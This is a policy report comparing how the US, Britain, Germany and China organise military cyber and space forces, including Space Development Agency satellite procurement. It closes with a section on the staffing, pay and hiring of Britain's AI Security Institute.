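Readiness is harder to assess. Most space units work from their home bases around the clock, so they used to have little time to prepare for an enemy who attacks satellites. The Space Force now rotates units through periods of preparation, readiness and operations. In 2023 its main operational command calculated that it had nearly 2,000 fewer military personnel than the rotation required. Two years later the calculated gap was down to several hundred, mostly because leaders had changed their assumptions about the crews needed. Officials have also told GAO that heavy workloads are causing burnout and raising the risk of mistakes.

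None of this shows whether the country would have done better by leaving space in the Air Force, because there is no comparison case and too much else changed after 2019. China and Russia were developing ways to attack satellites, which would have given Congress a reason to spend more on space under any organisation. Launches also rose from 16 in 2017 to 144 in 2024, mainly because of private companies. A fair comparison would need staffing and readiness measures from before 2019, taken in the same way as today's, and an estimate of what the Air Force would have done with the same money.

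Supporters of a separate service expected it to look after space jobs better than the Air Force, which has many other priorities. In the 2025 staffing figures, the Space Force had filled 75 per cent of the posts it said it needed, while the Air Force had filled 78 per cent of the support posts at the same bases and commands. The comparison is rough, because satellite engineers are harder to find than security guards, and it doesn't prove that the Space Force manages its people worse. But creating a separate service has not been enough to get space jobs filled.

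## Buying cyber tools and satellites faster

When Cyber Command opened in 2010, it had no power to buy its own equipment, so the armed services bought it for the command. The command now controls a large budget but still depends on the services to run its biggest programmes. The Space Development Agency, which the Pentagon founded in 2019 and moved into the Space Force in 2022, signs its own contracts and orders a new batch of satellites about every two years. The agency buys quickly, but it has launched satellites before showing that they can work together.

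### Cyber Command's first buying power

In the defence act for 2016, Congress let Cyber Command make its own purchases, up to $75 million, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020). The command's purchasing chief handled urgent needs, while the Army and the Air Force kept buying the large systems that all the command's teams were supposed to share.

In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed removing the cap. It also warned Cyber Command not to attempt very large programmes, which it lacked the capacity and expertise to manage. The warning was reasonable, but the command's staff could hardly learn to run large programmes while the services were running them all.

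### Four systems, two buyers

Since 2019, Cyber Command has called the shared systems the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. A team ordered to disrupt an enemy's network can rehearse in the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, which the Army began in 2016, and carry out the attack through the Joint Common Access Platform, which the Army began in 2020. The Air Force's Unified Platform stores the data the team collects and lets others search it. A second Air Force system, Joint Cyber Command and Control, shows commanders what is happening, partly by drawing on Unified Platform.

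These systems are much more useful if they can exchange data, but GAO found in 2020 that Cyber Command had set no goals for making them do so. Three of the four programmes were under way before the command tried to link them. By August 2020 the architecture was still little more than a diagram. Staff from different programmes were sharing information informally, in what they called a "coalition of the willing".

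Labelling was one practical problem. The Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force each had a separate platform for collecting cyber data, in different formats. Unified Platform could search all of the data only if each system labelled it the same way at the moment of collection, and Cyber Command had not chosen the labels. If two services recorded an intruder's address under different headings, an analyst searching under one heading could miss the other service's records.

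Cyber Command's officials said they had put speed ahead of broader goals because tactics could change within days or even hours. They also said they had concentrated on building the Cyber Mission Force until 2018. Both explanations are plausible, but connecting systems usually gets harder once separate teams have built them.

The command approved its first goals for linking the systems in September 2021. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2022) describes a document with sample missions. In one mission, operators use one system to share information with other federal agencies and another to research a threat to an American facility. Officials from two of the programmes said such examples helped them understand what they were supposed to build.

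Staffing was a bigger obstacle. The office responsible for making the systems work together had seven people and thought it needed about 55. Cyber Command had to justify the extra posts and did not expect to begin filling them until fiscal 2025. In the meantime, staff worked on whatever problem seemed most urgent, regardless of which office they belonged to. The Army and Air Force programme managers heard from several people at Cyber Command and could not tell who had the authority to make decisions.

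Cyber Command also had to judge at least once a year whether each of three programmes was worth its cost. Its officials had thought the programmes' managers were supposed to request these reviews, and scheduled them only after GAO raised the matter. The officials had no measures of whether the systems improved operations. For example, the Joint Common Access Platform's managers tracked how often the software failed, which helps engineers fix it but doesn't show whether it helps a team complete a mission faster. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that later reviews should use better measures.

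General Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that common standards had sped up the development of new tools and the flow of data between the systems. That would be an improvement on 2020, but he gave no figures.

### Control of the budget

The defence act for 2022 gave Cyber Command's leader control over planning and spending the money for the Cyber Mission Force, starting in fiscal 2024. Until then, the commander had overseen only about $600 million, according to DefenseScoop. Rudd now controls nearly $4 billion, which is far more, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. Inside Defense reported that the command requested $1.1 billion for research, development and procurement in fiscal 2024, as part of a five-year plan worth $6 billion.

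Before the change, the Air Force funded Unified Platform, and its leaders also had aircraft to pay for. Cyber Command can now protect that money itself, but the services' programme offices kept running the programmes, according to DefenseScoop (2023). If Cyber Command wants Unified Platform to handle a new kind of data, it can write the requirement and set aside the funds, but an Air Force office still manages the contractors.

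The command has gained some influence over that work. In 2023 General Nakasone told lawmakers that the Pentagon's purchasing chief was giving the command more technical authority over the architecture (ExecutiveGov, 2023). It now has an executive office for the architecture. In April 2026 it still lacked milestone decision authority, the power to decide when a programme is ready for its next stage. Rudd said the Pentagon was working to transfer this power from the services.

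The defence act for 2026 did not complete the transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act required the commander to set up processes for coordinating the Cyber Mission Force's budget, and it added AI spending to the yearly review of how the command uses its budget powers.

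### A new batch of satellites every two years

The Pentagon founded the Space Development Agency in March 2019, outside the organisation that already bought military satellites. The existing process had a poor record. One missile-warning programme cost 261 per cent more than its original estimate, and its first satellite launched nine years late, according to GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025). Satellites in high orbits last about 14 years on average, and engineers can rarely upgrade them after launch. Military users therefore tend to ask for everything they might want, which makes the satellites slower and more expensive to build. These satellites are also few and easy to find, which makes them attractive targets.

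The agency is instead building a network of at least 300 to 500 small satellites in low orbit. Some will watch for missiles and others will relay data. Each should last about five years, so the agency plans to buy replacements indefinitely, in batches it calls tranches. An enemy would have to destroy many satellites to disable the network, and each batch can use newer technology than the last. The Pentagon expects to spend nearly $35 billion on the network by the end of fiscal 2029.

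Companies compete for each batch and agree to a fixed price. The agreements are exempt from the usual federal contracting rules, which makes them more attractive to firms that don't normally work for the Pentagon. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the agency was paying far less per satellite than the Pentagon had in the past. But nobody has a reliable estimate of what the whole network will cost to build and run.

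Fixed prices also encourage companies to leave if the work is harder than they expected. Raytheon agreed in early 2023 to build seven satellites, but by the end of the year it had asked to end the contract. Its representatives said they had underestimated the software needed, such as software that lets a satellite keep working after it loses contact with the ground.

The ground system has a different kind of contract, under which the government covers the contractor's costs. The estimated cost for the first operational batch rose from $325 million to nearly $445 million in about two years. The contractor, General Dynamics, had thought its job was to build the ground system and connect it to the satellite companies' own control systems, but after the contract was signed, the agency asked it to help integrate the entire network.

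### Planned and actual launches

The agency planned to start launching Tranche 0, a set of 28 demonstration satellites, in September 2022. It launched the first ten in April 2023, another 13 that September, and the last four in February 2024, for a total of 27.

Tranche 1, the first batch meant for everyday military use, was due to start launching in September 2024, but its first 21 satellites reached orbit on 10 September 2025. *Production scaling woes delay next Space Development Agency launches* (Albon, 2024) attributes the delays mainly to suppliers with money troubles that were struggling to increase production. The agency paid two satellite contractors $40 million in incentive fees to try to keep to the revised schedule.

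After a second launch in autumn 2025, deliveries paused until 16 July 2026. By then, 63 of the 126 planned relay satellites were in orbit, according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026). Turner's *SpaceX Launches 21 Satellites in Vandenberg Launch After Delay* (2026) reports that the agency launched another 21 on 10 October.

Even with the delays, this is fast for the Pentagon. The agency signed the first satellite contracts for Tranche 1 in about February 2022, and the first launch came roughly three and a half years later. The average weapons programme takes about 12 years to deliver anything to its users. The comparison somewhat overstates the agency's speed, because a satellite in orbit is of limited use to a commander until the network around it works.

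### Unproven laser links

The network depends on lasers, which can carry data 10 to 40 times faster than radio. A laser beam is also about a thousand times narrower, which makes it harder to intercept but harder to aim. To connect, two satellites first point wide beams at each other's estimated position. Each then corrects its aim by observing the other's beam. Finally, both narrow their beams and hold them steady while data passes. This is easier when one satellite follows another along the same orbit. Satellites in different orbits may be travelling at more than 17,000 miles an hour in different directions, and soon have to connect to other satellites instead.

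The agency planned for Tranche 0 to demonstrate a mesh network, which routes data automatically from satellite to satellite. GAO identified eight capabilities that this would require, such as linking terminals from different manufacturers and sending data between orbits. Of the four companies that built the satellites, SpaceX had demonstrated three of the eight capabilities by December 2024, another company had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. The first company to connect two of its own satellites took about 11 months to do so.

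York Space Systems and SpaceX then linked their satellites to each other, but both used terminals from the same supplier. The agency still had no proof in orbit that terminals from different suppliers could connect, which a network with many builders requires. Starlink, SpaceX's commercial network of about 5,000 satellites, already relied on laser links, so the basic idea was sound. The hard part was getting several companies to achieve the same result using a new government standard.

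The standard kept changing. The agency finalised the version for Tranche 0 five months after the version in its request for Tranche 1 bids. It has clarified ambiguous passages, but contractors told GAO that two companies could follow the standard and still build terminals that could not connect to each other.

The agency had meanwhile committed almost $10 billion to Tranches 1 and 2. Late launches caused only part of this overlap, because the agency had signed the first Tranche 1 contracts about seven months before Tranche 0 was due to launch in September 2022.

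### The agency's defence

GAO recommended in February 2025 that the agency prove the basic laser network in orbit before launching Tranche 1. The Pentagon accepted this and three related recommendations, but said it was already carrying them out. It considered Tranche 0 to have met the minimum standard. GAO disagreed, pointing out that the standard had changed. The original plan was to demonstrate a mesh network, but the Pentagon's reply referred only to showing that one was feasible.

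The agency says it treats each batch as independent, so trouble with one should not hold up the next. A regular schedule lets it respond to new threats and gives companies a reason to invest in factories. Some suppliers have expanded production in the United States because they expect more orders. If the agency had waited for Tranche 0 to demonstrate everything, it might still have had no Tranche 1 contracts at the end of 2024, and some of those suppliers could have given up.

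But a short interval between batches leaves little time to learn. To meet the launch date, one contractor launched its Tranche 0 missile-tracking satellites without the software to process images on board. It first loaded the software onto a satellite in March 2025, nearly two years later, after it had already received the materials for its next two batches. Another contractor described using "band-aid" fixes, such as correcting a fault with software in Tranche 1 and leaving the hardware repair for Tranche 2. This helps only if the company wins a Tranche 2 contract.

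Mistakes also do more harm as the batches grow. Tranche 1 needed about ten times as many laser terminals as Tranche 0. Engineers can send new software to a satellite, but they cannot replace a badly designed terminal in orbit. According to Space Daily, the laser network was still unproven in July 2026. By then, the first Tranche 1 satellites were about a sixth of the way through their expected lives.

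### Requirements, contracts and tests

The two organisations divide the work of buying quite differently:

| | Cyber Command's shared systems | Space Development Agency's satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets requirements | Cyber Command | The agency, after consulting military users |
| Who signs contracts | Army and Air Force | The agency |
| How often the design can change | Every few months, since the systems are mainly software | About every two years for hardware; software can change in orbit |
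| Who tests the result | Operators try new versions, and Cyber Command reviews their value each year | Contractors and a Navy laboratory test parts on the ground; the agency decides what to demonstrate in orbit |

Cyber Command benefits from being close to its users, because its own teams operate the systems. The Air Force delivered new versions of Unified Platform about every three months, so a bad decision about the software could be corrected quickly.

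The Space Development Agency is exempt from the Pentagon's usual process for setting requirements, which saves time. Instead, it holds a council twice a year with combatant commands, intelligence agencies and other users. The council's charter says they decide together what goes into each batch of satellites. But officials from three combatant commands told GAO that the meetings consisted of a presentation by the agency, and one of the three suspected that the agency had already made its decisions. Some users learned about the programme's progress from the agency's LinkedIn posts. The agency's director was surprised that commands found the process opaque, and officials said they were updating the charter.

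The agency can move quickly partly because it holds shorter meetings with fewer people. But users who can't influence a design may get a satellite that doesn't cover the area they need, and may not find out for years.

The agency also relied heavily on contractors to judge whether their own technology was ready. It rated the Tranche 2 satellites as more mature than those in Tranche 1, although the Tranche 2 design was less advanced. It treated each missile-tracking satellite as a single piece of technology, so a good overall rating could hide a weak component, such as the laser terminal.

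The Naval Research Laboratory independently tested whether terminals from different companies could connect in a laboratory. For Tranche 0, it tested only whether their signals were compatible. For Tranche 1, it also tested whether a terminal could find and follow another. Its staff warned that ground tests could not fully reproduce some conditions in space, such as extreme changes in temperature.

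The agency then launched the first Tranche 1 satellites before it had finished testing the ground system that would run them. General Dynamics compared the problem to two crews laying railway tracks that fail to meet. General Dynamics staff were holding 22 working groups a week with the satellite companies to fix such mismatches, but the companies limited what they shared to protect their trade secrets.

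Congress has added some protection for independent testing of cyber systems. The defence act for 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to make a formal certification to Congress before eliminating certain "red teams", which attack the Pentagon's own systems to find weaknesses. This keeps testers in place, but a programme's managers still have to act on what the testers find.

### Money without buyers, speed without testing

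Cyber Command gained control of its budget in fiscal 2024, a year before it expected to start filling the posts needed to make its systems work together. Budget control still gave it leverage, since the armed services can no longer take money from cyber programmes to pay for something else. But Congress cannot create experienced staff by transferring budget control, and Cyber Command needs them to choose contractors, assess their estimates and notice when two systems won't connect.

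Cyber Command could leave the contracts with the Army and the Air Force, which already employ engineers and contract managers. It would then avoid competing for more of these scarce experts, and this could work well if the services followed its priorities. If they delay its work, Cyber Command needs the authority to make decisions itself and enough engineers and contract managers of its own to use that authority, which would have taken more than seven people.

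The Space Development Agency shows that a government buyer can order complicated equipment every two years and attract new companies to build it. Pentagon officials have suggested it as a model for purchasing reform, and President Trump ordered a review of the department's purchasing policies in April 2025 because weapons were taking too long to arrive. Anyone following this model should also adopt the changes the agency has made since Tranche 1. For Tranche 3, it hired a separate company for $55 million to make the satellites and ground system work together, and asked bidders to report their actual costs every year.

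The agency could also link the size of each order to test results. It might buy enough satellites to keep suppliers in business, then order the rest once terminals from different makers had connected in orbit. This would be slower, but Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that proving each batch before launching the next could save hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years.

So far the agency has kept to its schedule. In December 2025 it reported awarding about $3.5 billion in contracts for 72 Tranche 3 satellites, at least seven months before Tranche 1 had a proven laser network.

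## Cyber and space forces in Britain, Germany and China

Other governments have organised the same kinds of specialists differently. Britain's armed forces and intelligence agencies share one organisation for carrying out cyberattacks. Germany gathered its military cyber and IT staff under one command in 2017 and made it a full military service in 2024. China put space, cyber and electronic warfare into a single force in 2015, then broke it up a little over eight years later.

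### One British force, two superiors

Britain's National Cyber Force (NCF) began work in April 2020, according to the BBC's *National Cyber Force to be based in Samlesbury*, and the prime minister announced it that November. It disrupts the networks and devices of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Four organisations supply its staff, and the NCF's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) lists what each contributes. The Ministry of Defence provides military planning, and its laboratory, Dstl, provides scientists. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, provides global intelligence, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, provides expertise in recruiting agents and getting secret technology into place. Once the force reaches its planned size, about half its people should come from defence and half from the intelligence agencies.

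The commander of Britain's National Cyber Force reports jointly to the general in charge of the Ministry of Defence's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and to the director of GCHQ, according to the force's *About us* page. The foreign and defence secretaries are both accountable for what the force does. This differs from the American dual hat, in which one officer leads two organisations.

If GCHQ is reading messages on a server that a military commander wants to disable, the NCF's commander has to satisfy both superiors, and a serious disagreement would presumably go to the two ministers. The prime minister is the obvious final arbiter, as chair of the National Security Council, which sets the force's priorities. But the NCF has not said publicly how it settles such conflicts or how often they arise.

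Britain also has less of a legal divide between soldiers and spies than the United States, because its military and intelligence staff work within the same legal framework. The NCF's operations must fit GCHQ's functions under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, and they need warrants or authorisations under that act or other surveillance laws. In armed conflict, the laws of war also apply.

The government promised the National Cyber Force (NCF) more than £5 billion before 2030. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, said in 2021 that it would employ thousands of hackers and analysts by 2030. His ministry refused to give IT Pro a figure, citing operational security (*UK's National Cyber Force will be based in Samlesbury*). *How Lancashire won the battle for cyber space* (Henderson, 2021) cites insiders who expected 2,000 to 3,000 jobs. The NCF still publishes no staffing figures, so outsiders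 cannot tell whether it is on course to meet Wallace's target.

The headquarters of Britain's National Cyber Force (NCF) is in Samlesbury, a Lancashire village with a large BAE Systems aircraft factory. It was reportedly chosen over Manchester, where GCHQ already had an office. The NCF works with local schools, colleges and universities to find recruits, and runs bursary and direct-entry schemes. The site was also meant to bring most of the staff together. In 2023 the NCF acknowledged that its partners often had "very different cultures, processes and professional experiences". No public evidence suggests that the armed services opposed the NCF as some American service chiefs have opposed a proposed US Cyber Force, perhaps because each partner kept its own organisation.

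The force relies heavily on GCHQ, MI6 and the Ministry of Defence for technology. It tries to develop "blocks of capability" that it can adapt to different targets, and avoids spending much on tools that suit only one. It is probably as dependent on GCHQ as Cyber Command is on the NSA, but the dependence matters less in Britain because the government is not planning to separate the force from GCHQ.

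### What the NCF says it can do

Britain's National Cyber Force usually prefers to make an adversary's systems work badly for a while rather than destroy them, an approach it calls the "doctrine of cognitive effect". A terrorist group that loses a server may rent another within days, but if its messages keep arriving late or its files contain errors, its members may stop trusting their equipment or each other. The doctrine is consistent with Cyber Command's experience against the Islamic State.

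The force has not published measurements that would show whether this works. It admits that operators can often see that a device has stopped working but may struggle to tell whether that changed what the adversary did. It also refuses to confirm individual operations because doing so would help adversaries defend themselves.

A parliamentary committee and an independent commissioner oversee the NCF, but much of what they see is secret. American auditors have published detailed accounts of Cyber Command's unfilled posts and slow training. No comparable accounts of the NCF are public, so the British partnership may look smoother than the American arrangement partly because outsiders know less about it.

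### A single customer for cyber operations

The UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review found "pockets of excellence" in military cyber work that risked being "less than the sum of their parts". It recommended creating a command for cyber and electromagnetic warfare by the end of 2025 to coordinate this work. Offensive cyber operations would stay with the National Cyber Force.

The new command would handle all requests from within defence for the NCF's help. If an army headquarters and a naval task group both wanted help, the command would decide which request came first. It would also direct the defence of military networks and set the content of cyber training. The army, navy and air force would keep their own specialists.

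By December 2025 the ministry had launched the organisation as the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, according to Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *100 days of cyber specialist operations command* (2025). Despite its name, it is closer to a coordinating office than to the Cyber Force that Americans are debating. The reviewers modelled it on UK Space Command, a joint command that leads on space for all the services. Britain therefore has no separate service for cyber or space.

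The reviewers wanted civilians and reservists to fill most of the new posts because the civilian sector has more of the expertise. They acknowledged that defence had "crucial recruitment challenges". A ministry press release, reproduced in UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*, promotes a direct-entry scheme for military cyber recruits, with starting pay above £40,000.

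In RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review*, Joe Devanny considers these changes sensible but finds the review light on detail. He had urged the reviewers to examine the lessons of setting up the NCF, but they mostly concentrated on tidying up defence's own cyber work. He thinks this was natural, because the NCF is "not fully owned by defence". Partnerships are harder to reform because a review of one partner can reorganise only that partner's share.

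### Germany's fourth service

In April 2016, the German defence ministry (BMVg) explained why it wanted a cyber command. It said that cyberattacks were cheap, that attackers could hide their identity, and that many attacks stayed below the threshold of a military assault. Several allies already had their own cyber organisations. The Cyber and Information Domain command opened in April 2017 and soon had between 13,000 and 14,000 soldiers and civilians, most of them from existing units.

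Germany's command gathers intelligence, attacks or jams enemy systems, and runs and defends the military's own IT. Many of its people therefore do work that the American commission on a Cyber Force would leave with the existing services, and probably only a minority are hackers.

Germany has reorganised its cyber command repeatedly. Under the CIR 2.0 plan, it created one subordinate command for reconnaissance and effects and another for IT services in April 2023, and planned to merge two of the command's schools a year later. In April 2024 the defence ministry decided on a new structure for the whole Bundeswehr, which it supplemented with BMVg's *Osnabrücker Erlass* (2024). Cyber became the fourth service, beside the army, air force and navy. Germany had founded its space command in 2021 inside the air force rather than the cyber command.

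The service has its own chief, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum. Unlike the head of Cyber Command, he does not also run an intelligence agency. Germany's foreign intelligence service answers to the chancellery. The new service has equal status but is still unfamiliar. Daum's article about it in a September 2025 issue of Behörden Spiegel (2025), a magazine for public officials, had the subtitle "Was ist das?" ("What is that?").

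Making a cyber force a separate service does not by itself bring in more specialists. The Bundeswehr has been short of soldiers for years, and its cyber service competes with private employers for many of the people it wants. The service fills some of the gap with reservists, and the Bundeswehr's reservist handbook, *Reservistendienst*, presents reserve duty as a "second career" for people with civilian qualifications. Soldiers in all four German services are already on one federal pay scale, so a separate service could not equalize pay, as American supporters of a Cyber Force want theirs to do.

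The constitution limits the service in two ways. It makes a civilian administration responsible for equipping the armed forces, so the service's chief can say what the service needs, but a civilian agency normally buys it. It also allows the armed forces to be used only for defence and for other purposes it expressly permits.

Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad under a 1994 Constitutional Court ruling and a 2005 law. Lawmakers wrote these rules with troops in mind, and it is harder to say when a hacker at a desk in Germany is part of an armed deployment. A public debate before a secret cyberattack could also warn the target. In an emergency, parliament can approve a deployment afterwards, but a cyber operation that takes months to prepare may not qualify. Britain's system of ministerial approval and secret warrants suits covert operations better, but gives elected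 representatives less say over each one.

### China's merger

Xi Jinping created the Strategic Support Force in December 2015, as part of an overhaul of the Chinese military that broke up four powerful central departments left over from the Cold War and gave wartime command to five regional headquarters. The new force took over electronic intelligence, electronic warfare and cyberattack from one of the old departments, and satellites and space launches from another. Dahm (2024), in *A Disturbance in the Force*, estimates that it may have grown to between 200,000 and 250,000 people, or 10 to 12 per cent of China's active-duty military. That would make it more than ten times the size of the American Space Force.

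Xi hoped that specialists in different kinds of information warfare would work better together. If a regional commander wanted to blind an enemy fleet, for example, one organisation could jam its radar, interfere with its satellites and break into its networks. Between 2017 and 2019 the force also took over the organisation that ran the military's main communications networks.

On 19 April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its space and cyber branches became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and its communications branch became the Information Support Force. All three now report directly to the Central Military Commission, the high command that Xi chairs. *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow 2025) calls the dissolution the only reversal of a Xi-era military reform.

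### Three explanations

China gave no reason for the dissolution. Foreign analysts have had to work from organisation charts, official speeches and the public appearances of generals.

John Costello and Joe McReynolds, two specialists on the Chinese military, suggest in the Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) that the force was always temporary. They compare it to a holding company in which scattered space and cyber units could mature before becoming independent. Their best evidence concerns grades, which work like ranks for organisations. The staff department meant to run the force's operations had the same grade as the headquarters of its space and cyber branches, so it had limited control over them. A reorganisation between 2017 and 2019 was a good opportunity to correct this, but it built up the separate branches further instead.

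Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, doubts that the force was meant to be temporary. The Chinese military had never before created a major headquarters purely as a stopgap, and Xi's remarks when the force was founded suggested that he expected it to last. China also merged its logistics units into a joint force in 2016 without first placing them in a temporary organisation. The odd grades could instead show that the reformers designed the force badly, or that they avoided a dispute over rank.

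Some signs of a breakup appeared before April 2024. The Pentagon's 2023 report on China already used the names Aerospace Force and Cyberspace Force, and Chinese-language media were predicting the split by January 2024. These signs suggest that Xi did not act on impulse, but they do not show that he had planned the split in 2015.

Corruption is another possible explanation, though China's Rocket Force survived a much worse corruption scandal. The force's commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in 2023 amid rumours of an investigation, and a former senior officer of the force, Li Shangfu, lost his job as defence minister that year. But Wuthnow notes that Li's offences concerned an earlier post in charge of equipment development. Ju later reappeared, and Wuthnow found no sign that the authorities had charged him. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving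 the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) notes only that a Communist Party meeting in July 2024 did not mention Ju's case.

Wuthnow thinks the force had become an unnecessary layer of management. Its space and cyber staff kept doing the same jobs in the same places and coordinated little with each other. The extra headquarters also made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. Costello and McReynolds also describe the branches as largely separate, so this part of Wuthnow's explanation has the widest support. Less evidence supports a related theory that the force's leaders embarrassed Xi by failing to pass on information about the Chinese balloon that drifted over the United States in February 2023. Costello and McReynolds list the balloon among several incidents that might have hastened the breakup, but nobody has published evidence of what Xi knew.

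Dahm suspects a combination of these explanations. He warns against treating the dissolution as proof that the experiment failed, since China is still investing heavily in the same capabilities. But the poor coordination between the branches is hard to reconcile with the original purpose of putting them together.

### After the split

The new structure gives China's high command more direct control but also more to supervise. Four services, five regional commands and four support forces now report to the Central Military Commission. Wuthnow warned in 2025 that Xi could give the commission only part of his time and that its other members lacked technical expertise. By July 2026, after 18 months of purges, the commission had only two members left, according to Intelligence Online's *La recomposition de la Commission militaire centrale a commencé* (2026). The commission's staff can do much of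 the routine work but may struggle to settle a dispute between two generals over scarce satellites or cyber teams.

A regional commander preparing for a war over Taiwan still does not own the space and cyber units needed for it. The centre has to decide how many to send and how many to keep for a crisis elsewhere. Wuthnow expects the breakup of the Strategic Support Force to make such transfers somewhat easier, because the new forces rank one step below the regional commands. The Strategic Support Force had the same grade as those commands, and its leaders could have their own views about where units should go.

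According to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026), the Pentagon's 2025 report found that China was still struggling to integrate its information and cyber forces after the 2024 restructuring, and that this would probably limit its use of cyber operations against Taiwan. Much of the Pentagon's information dates from late 2024 or early 2025, so the findings may reflect only the early disruption.

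### The price of each structure

Britain's partnership was probably the least disruptive to start. GCHQ and the armed forces kept their own organisations and lent the NCF their existing people, tools and legal authority. The difficulties came later, in reconciling different working cultures and answering to two superiors. Five years after the NCF began work, the Ministry of Defence still needed another organisation to decide what to ask the NCF to do.

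Germany spread the disruption over seven years. It moved most of the people in 2017, so the command already had a working headquarters and a chain of command when it became a service in 2024. An American Cyber Force would have to make more of these changes at once, although the CSIS commission also recommended a phased approach. One drawback of the German approach was that staff went through another internal reorganisation only a year before the command became a service.

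China reorganised its specialists on a far larger scale, and had to do it twice. The second reorganisation may have been less disruptive than it looks on an organisation chart, because the space and cyber branches had never really merged. For the same reason, China probably gained little from the branches' eight years under common leadership. Lauryn Williams concludes in CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* that a standalone force does not automatically integrate the specialists inside it.

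Williams also argues that the United States may not need to get a new structure right the first time, since China was willing to change course. That is reasonable advice for a command or office that a minister can reorganise, but riskier for a new American military service. Xi could dissolve the Strategic Support Force without persuading a legislature, whereas Congress would create a new service by law and would probably have to pass another law to abolish it.

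## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI testing body without passing a law. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and in June it appointed an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, as chair. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was advancing. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion.

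Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers can redirect it by announcement. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute and, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), strengthened its focus on security risks. By July it was recruiting someone to lead work on criminal misuse, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported.

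In June 2026 AISI advertised for a new director to help run an organisation of about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). The technical staff has more than tripled in number since May 2024. The other employees work on policy, operations and national security. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, probably because it included only the technical staff.

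The government has backed AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million. ABC News's comparison with the American centre implies AISI receives around $80 million a year. At that rate, the total would cover about six years. AISI promises recruits "ample compute" but does not say how much.

### Paying engineers more than their managers

AISI cannot match the companies it tests, but it pays far more than the civil service normally would. It splits each technical salary into ordinary civil service pay and a technical allowance. An August 2026 advert, AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives the full scale:

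| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Senior civil servants in the lowest grade, who usually run divisions, earn £86,000 to £117,800, according to the UK government's *SCS Pay 2026-27 Practitioner Guide* (2026). An engineer at level 6 or 7 therefore earns more than any of them. AISI advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a top engineer could also earn more than a newly appointed director.

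The split also saves the government money. The government pays 28.97 per cent of base pay into each employee's pension but nothing on the allowance. For someone at level 7, its contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it were based on the full salary.

The pay is less remarkable by American standards. In May 2026, £145,000 was worth about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale that IFP used to estimate the cost of a larger CAISSI. Some of AISI's staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, so money can't be the main attraction. AISI also offers access to models before release, the freedom to publish some of its research, and a direct line to the prime minister's office.

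### Hiring without open competition

Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months. AI companies often take about a week from application to first day. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring. The law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that AISI's hiring met this test because the work was urgent and nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

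The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a "class approval" that lets AISI hire a limited number of people for a defined type of job without asking the commission about each one. In return, AISI has to interview candidates on both technical skill and behaviour and regularly report its appointments to the commission, which publishes the names of the most senior appointees. The commission started with a small pilot, expanded it after seeing AISI's reports, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

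AISI still tests applicants thoroughly. Those for the programme manager's job faced a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. They also needed security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in Britain. That could exclude many of the best candidates from abroad, although AISI can offer some jobs to people of any nationality. A 25-year-old American who came to AISI after Harvard leads a red team that attacks AI models.

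Most people hired this way do not get permanent jobs. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior AISI appointments between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. AISI also takes people on secondment from other employers.

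The AI Security Institute's leaders come from both AI companies and the intelligence agencies. According to the institute, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, which also supplies staff to the National Cyber Force. The National Cyber Security Centre turns the cyber team's findings into advice for businesses.

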